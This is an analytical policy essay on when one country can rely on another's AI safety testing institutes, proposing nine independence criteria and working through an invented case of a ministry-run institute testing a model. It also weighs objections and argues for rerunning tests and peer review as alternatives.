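How much independence a government demands appears to depend on whether a fundamental right is at stake, whether the foreign state might itself break the rules, and whether anyone can check the result afterwards.

Fundamental rights matter because courts enforce them against governments that would rather compromise. The EU's Charter requires an independent data protection authority, and the Court of Justice relied on the Charter to annul Privacy Shield while the Commission was defending it. The state's own conduct matters because a data regulator supervises police forces and ministries, whereas a health ministry gains little from substandard tablets that its own citizens also take. A government that can check a result itself depends less on whoever produced it, as when the FDA tests the tablets or visits the factory.

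Data protection has all three features, so it cannot show which of them explains the outcome. The regimes that fit the explanation poorly are more informative.

Energy regulation suggests that a strict independence test can apply even when no fundamental right is at stake. The Court of Justice requires energy regulators to be completely independent, although nobody has a Charter right to a fair network tariff. But the state has a clear interest in the regulator's decisions, because governments often own shares in energy companies and voters blame governments for high bills.

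Medicines inspection suggests that high stakes alone do not lead to a requirement for regulator independence. A contaminated drug can kill, and the Charter provides for a high level of health protection, yet the EU-US annex has no rule against government influence on inspectors. The size of the possible harm seems to matter less than whether a legal text requires an independent authority and whether the accepting side can do its own checks.

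The European Commission's 2011 decision to declare Chinese audit oversight equivalent fits less well. One would expect a strict test of independence, because the Chinese state owns many large companies and foreign officials could not see the audit papers. The United States insisted only on access to the papers, which suggests that access can partly replace independence.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework fits worst. All three features point to a strict test, yet recognition continues even though the president can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. In 2023 the European Commission had also accepted supervision by the Department of Transportation, whose head never had job protection. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, by Propp and Swire, defends the arrangements for complaints about surveillance. Even if that defence is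 right, the supervision of companies has lost the independence on which the Commission relied.

The three features predict fairly well what the Court of Justice will demand, and less well what the European Commission will do. The Commission applies the same law, but it negotiated the arrangement, on which thousands of companies now depend. Who applies the test, and what they would lose by withdrawing recognition, probably matters as much as anything in the test.

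A rival explanation is that lawmakers reuse existing rules out of habit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that rules on independent evaluation are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, and that lawmakers borrow them from those fields instead of designing them for AI. The EU's AI Act fits this explanation, since its rules for private assessors come from product safety law and its strictest independence rule, for AI in policing and justice, comes from data protection. That strictest rule also fits the other explanation, because the state is the user of AI in those areas. The regimes are few and most involve the EU, so they cannot settle which explanation is better.

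AI oversight has a mixture of these features. Only some uses of AI affect fundamental rights. The state promotes AI, buys it and sometimes defends its own developers against foreign regulators, so it is an interested party almost everywhere. Another country can check a result by retesting the model if it is free to download, but only invited testers can examine a model that a company has not released.

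### Nine criteria

How much an accepting country, B, needs to know about an overseer in country A should depend on what B gives up. There are three main uses:

- **Accepting a test result.** B treats A's report on one model as evidence and still makes its own decision.
- **Accepting an audit.** A report by an auditor in A satisfies a requirement in B's law.
- **Waiving oversight.** B stops examining A's developers and leaves that to A's overseer.

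For audits, the criteria apply to the auditor and to any public body that oversees auditors. No government has adopted such a list, and the ratings are a matter of judgement.

| Criterion | Where it comes from | Test result | Audit | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instructions on individual findings | The German ruling of 2010 | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Fixed terms and for-cause removal | The Hungarian ruling of 2014 and the FTC dismissals | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
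| Own staff and budget | The Austrian ruling of 2012 | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
| No financial tie to developers | Financial audit rules and the Gujarat pollution experiment | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Separation from bodies that promote or buy AI | The US testing centre's mandate to resist foreign regulation | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
| Power to obtain evidence | The Safe Harbour ruling and the dispute over Chinese audit firms | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
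| Freedom to publish | METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Court review | The Privacy Shield ruling | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
| Duty to report changes, which triggers reassessment | The *Latombe* judgment and the European response to *Slaughter* | Helpful | Essential | Essential |

A ban on instructions is easy to write but hard to verify. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators write down the question, the model version and the methods before they start, and justify any later change. If A sent this plan to B along with the report, B could see whether a planned test had been dropped, but not whether a cautious institute had avoided proposing a test.

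The ban on financial ties has to cover more than shares and fees. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an independent evaluation as one free of undue influence from developers and from suppliers of infrastructure, such as computing power and access to models. They examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa. Where African teams designed the tests but others controlled the resources, the teams' independence never rose above "partial". They acknowledge that this result is partly built into their definitions. It still points to free computing credits that a developer can withdraw, which conflict-of-interest forms tend to miss.

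Past employment is different. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has had connections with a leading developer, and discusses the American securities regulator's detailed rules on auditors' relationships with clients. B could follow that approach by asking about current ties and recent jobs.

The institute can run a single test without a legal power to demand evidence, because a contract can give it enough access. An audit that satisfies a legal requirement does need that power, since a developer could otherwise pass by showing the auditor only selected files. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid outcome, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. They also suggest that a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access.

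An evaluator with "freedom to publish" may still withhold dangerous details, such as instructions for a cyberattack. At a minimum, it must be able to tell B everything relevant in confidence, and to tell the public its conclusion and what it has left out. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tiers, in which the developer and the evaluators' overseer receive the full report and the public receives a structured statement of its scope, result and limits. Under cross-border recognition, B's regulator would also receive the full report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that strict review by the developer could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns, and suggests legal protection for evaluators who keep to the agreed scope and methods.

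A country that accepts a foreign regulator's test results can still make its own decision. It therefore helps if the regulator has secure terms, separate staff, distance from AI promotion and court review, but these are not essential. The FDA accepts reports from inspectors inside health ministries for the same reason. A country that waives its own oversight has no later chance to correct a mistake, so it needs the foreign regulator to have all four. Court review must also let the recognising country or its residents challenge a failure to act, since that would harm them most.

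The duty to report changes should list the events that count: the early departure of an institute's head, a new mandate, a ban on publishing, a large budget cut or the loss of access to a developer's models. Without such a list, the body that granted recognition decides whether anything has changed. By 19 November, for example, the European Commission had announced no conclusion on the question about the FTC that Talus had raised for the data protection authorities in July. B's law could set a deadline, say 90 days, after which standing recognition lapses unless B renews it. It could also let someone outside the recognising ministry demand the review. Similarly, according to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill in Ohio would license private verifiers of AI systems and let the state revoke the licence if a verifier's independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete.

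None of the AI bodies compared earlier would meet all nine criteria. The EU's AI Office can compel developers to hand over evidence and courts can review its fines, but its head has no secure term and its staff work for the Commission. The British institute cannot compel anyone. On these criteria, no country should waive its own AI oversight yet. Several institutes could plausibly meet the three criteria essential for recognising a test result, although a foreign government would have to ask about their contracts with developers to confirm this.

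Independence is not the only limit on recognition. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not carry over automatically to a new version of a model, another jurisdiction or a different group of users. Even if a test in English were perfectly independent, B would learn little from it about how a model behaves in B's language.

### An invented example

In this invented example, country A has a large AI industry and country B has almost none. A company in A developed Model M, and A's safety institute tested it before release. The institute reports that M gives little help with biological weapons and completed 4% of several hundred hacking tasks. A asks B to accept this report so that B's hospitals and banks can buy M without another test.

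The institute belongs to A's economics ministry, which also promotes AI exports. Under A's law the institute's head has a five-year term, and ministers may not give instructions about findings and may dismiss the head only for misconduct. The testers are ministry employees. The developer let the institute use M for the test free of charge, under a contract that the developer could not cancel during the test, and made no other payment. The institute may send B its complete logs in confidence and may publish its conclusions. It cannot force a developer to provide anything, and no court reviews its work.

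On these facts B can accept the report as evidence. The law forbids instructions, the developer's support covered only the test, the developer could not withdraw it to punish a bad result, and B can read everything the testers recorded. The institute is part of the ministry, which is a reason for caution, so B should ask for the testing plan as well as the logs. B should also test M on its own hospitals' software and in its own language, which the report does not cover.

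B should refuse a larger request. If B's law required an annual audit of M's developer, the institute's work could not meet that requirement, because the institute sees only what the developer agrees to show it. Waiving oversight altogether would be worse, because the testers also work for a ministry that wants M to sell.

In a variant of this case, the institute published an unwelcome finding about another company in A two months before the test of M, and a week later the economics minister dismissed the institute's head. Everything else, including the law and the contract, stays the same.

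B should no longer accept the report on M by itself. The ban on instructions is still in force, but two months before the testers reported on M, the minister showed them what can happen after a finding he dislikes. This is prior compliance, and B could not find it in the logs because they omit the tests that the institute decided to avoid. The minister has also ignored the rule on dismissal, so B should put less trust in A's other written guarantees.

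B can still accept the institute's results from before the dismissal unless it has a particular reason to doubt them, just as earlier inspection reports stand when one side suspends an inspectorate under the medicines agreement. The unwelcome finding is, if anything, more credible because the institute published it against its government's interest. B could also accept the report on M if a rerun of part of the test, by B or by an institute in a third country, confirmed the results.

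If B had a standing arrangement to accept A's results, the dismissal would start the reassessment. A would have to explain in writing why it dismissed the head. If a court in A upheld a charge of misconduct, or reinstated the head, B could resume recognition. If A gave no explanation by the deadline, recognition would lapse.

The duty to explain a departure should fall on A because the real reason may be difficult to learn. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, briefly held or nearly held the post of director at the American testing centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* instead reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over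 his ties to Anthropic. Neither report connects the change with a test result. If the second is right, the decision could even have protected the centre from industry influence. A foreign government reading both would not know whether to trust the centre less or more.

The dismissal would do the most damage if B had waived its oversight. B would then have no testers of its own, no contract with the developer and no logs, and the model would already be in its hospitals. A country that waives oversight should at least keep a small team and a right of access that resumes when recognition ends.

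### Objections

The criteria leave most political choices with elected politicians. This matters because public officials should answer to voters, and an institute that nobody can overrule answers to no one. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court drew on James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officer to the president and from the president to the community. Under the criteria, ministers or parliaments can still decide which risks to regulate, how much risk to accept, how much money an institute gets and which kinds of model it should examine. They may not decide what a particular test found. Kalkar and colleagues draw the line in much the same place, since they would not let verifiers decide which risks call for regulation.

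This answer works well for measurements and less well for a waiver. Under a waiver, A's overseer supervises developers in B's place and has to choose which cases to open and which penalties to impose. Those choices are partly political, and B's voters would have given up control over them without gaining any control over A's officials. B therefore has a reason to keep the decisions at home, whatever it thinks of A's institute.

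National security is a harder problem, because the only results on biological weapons or cyberattacks may be classified, and sharing them in confidence mostly helps close allies. If A cannot show B its evidence even in confidence, B should not call its reliance on A "recognition". B can still act on a warning from A, as governments do with foreign intelligence, because acting on a false warning usually does less harm than ignoring a true one. B should be more careful when A says a model is safe but cannot share the evidence.

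The United States could object that its constitution excludes it from recognition. After *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect the leaders of a federal body that enforces the law from dismissal without cause, and noyb (2026) argues that no federal regulator could therefore replace the FTC in the EU-US framework. But the criteria above require that protection only for a waiver, so an American test result or audit could still qualify.

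State law offers another way to make oversight independent, because the president cannot dismiss the officials who run state schemes. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency designate private verifiers with "expertise, independence, and documented methods", Kalkar and colleagues report, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The laws begin to fill the gap in the oversight of AI auditors, although neither obliges developers to undergo an evaluation.

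The federal government may restrict that route. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, reports that within days of the ruling the FTC issued a policy statement asserting that federal consumer protection law could override certain state AI laws, although the statute has no express provision to that effect. The statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda, which would worry a foreign assessor. This does not prove that the ruling changed the FTC's position, since the agency's priorities have always shifted between administrations. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would go further by overriding some state AI laws and having the Commerce Department's testing centre license the private verifiers. A country that relied on those verifiers would then depend on a licensing body whose mandate includes resisting foreign regulation.

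noyb is right that a federal American overseer could not qualify for a waiver, but the EU's AI Office would also fail, so the criteria do not single out the United States. If hardly any overseer can qualify at present, it makes sense for countries to keep checking powerful models themselves as far as they can.

The shortage of experts is a more practical objection. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of leading developers, and report a warning that shared networks and ideas could produce a "monoculture". Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that rotating evaluators also has a drawback, because each newcomer has to learn a developer's systems from scratch. The best response is to exclude people with current financial ties, disclose any other ties and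 test evaluators' skills directly. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests, which give analysts samples with known answers, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. An organiser could give several institutes a model with a deliberately hidden ability and see which of them find it.

Recognition would also ease the shortage, because ten institutes would not all have to test the same model. But UK AISI considers the science too new for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A foreign ministry should therefore accept a result such as "M completed 4% of these tasks" and decline the conclusion "M is safe", whoever wrote the report.

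### Recognising results instead of institutions

The main alternative is to put less weight on who ran a test and more on whether others can repeat it. If B can rerun A's test and get the same result, it hardly matters who appoints the head of A's institute.

In the hypothetical report, M completed 4% of its hacking tasks. To check this, B picks 40 of those tasks at random, runs each once with the same settings, and decides in advance to accept the report if M completes three or fewer. If each task is treated as an independent draw, the report will pass about 93% of the time if the true rate is 4%, but only about 3% of the time if the true rate is 20%. A much smaller test than the original would therefore very likely expose a large understatement, and B would need a few competent engineers instead of a legal study of A's constitution.

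This approach also suits current law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that countries tend to name the same kinds of evaluation but not to state thresholds, so they could share measurements and each decide later what limit to set. *Looking ahead* (2025) proposes that the EU's AI Office and the British institute align their methods so that they can recognise each other's measurements of risk. The guidance that the network of institutes completed in 2026 would also help. According to UK AISI, it covers the settings used to generate a model's answers, the scoring criteria and the logs that evaluators should keep, which is most of what another institute would need to rerun an evaluation.

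This method is better where B can run the same version of a model, and B would then need only one of the three essential criteria for a test result, full disclosure. B can do so for every model that anyone can download. For an unreleased model, B needs the developer's permission, and for the most dangerous tests it may need a copy without safeguards, which few developers would give to a small country. After release, B could use the ordinary version, but its safeguards would lower the scores, so the comparison would work only if A had also tested that version.

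*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If A reports that M can break into a bank, B can confirm it by watching M do so. If A reports that M cannot, even a perfect rerun only confirms that M fails under A's instructions and with A's tools, and a more determined tester might have succeeded. B also cannot rerun a test that A chose not to run. Reassuring results are the ones that developers most want other countries to accept, but their value depends on how hard the testers tried, so B again needs to know who could have discouraged them.

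Joint teams partly solve this, because B's testers can press for a harder attempt while the test is under way. The institutes' joint exercises are less encouraging. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and also built the analysis tools. Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office ran some tests themselves in the exercise on AI agents. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, a leading institute ran them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the members best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools.

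It is unclear from the records whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger part. But a country that only contributes tasks and reads the output has not checked the test the way the FDA checks an inspectorate. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one strand of the work. A government that plans to rely on a joint result should insist on both.

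Joint teams also depend on governments continuing to take part. The network's 2024 *Mission Statement* planned for members to share results from domestic evaluations only "as appropriate". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. *Safer together*, written before the network's first meeting, recommended mutual recognition of evaluations but warned that political shifts could end cooperation and make overreliance on partners very damaging.

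Peer review requires less of governments, because the reviewers don't need access to unreleased models. Testers from other institutes could visit every few years, trace some evaluations through the logs, and interview staff about who saw a report before publication and what changed in it. Their findings would be better evidence of independence in practice than a statute, and the method would suit a new institute with no track record. Occasional visitors would probably not discover a minister's phone call pressuring the institute, but its testers would have someone outside their own government to tell about it.
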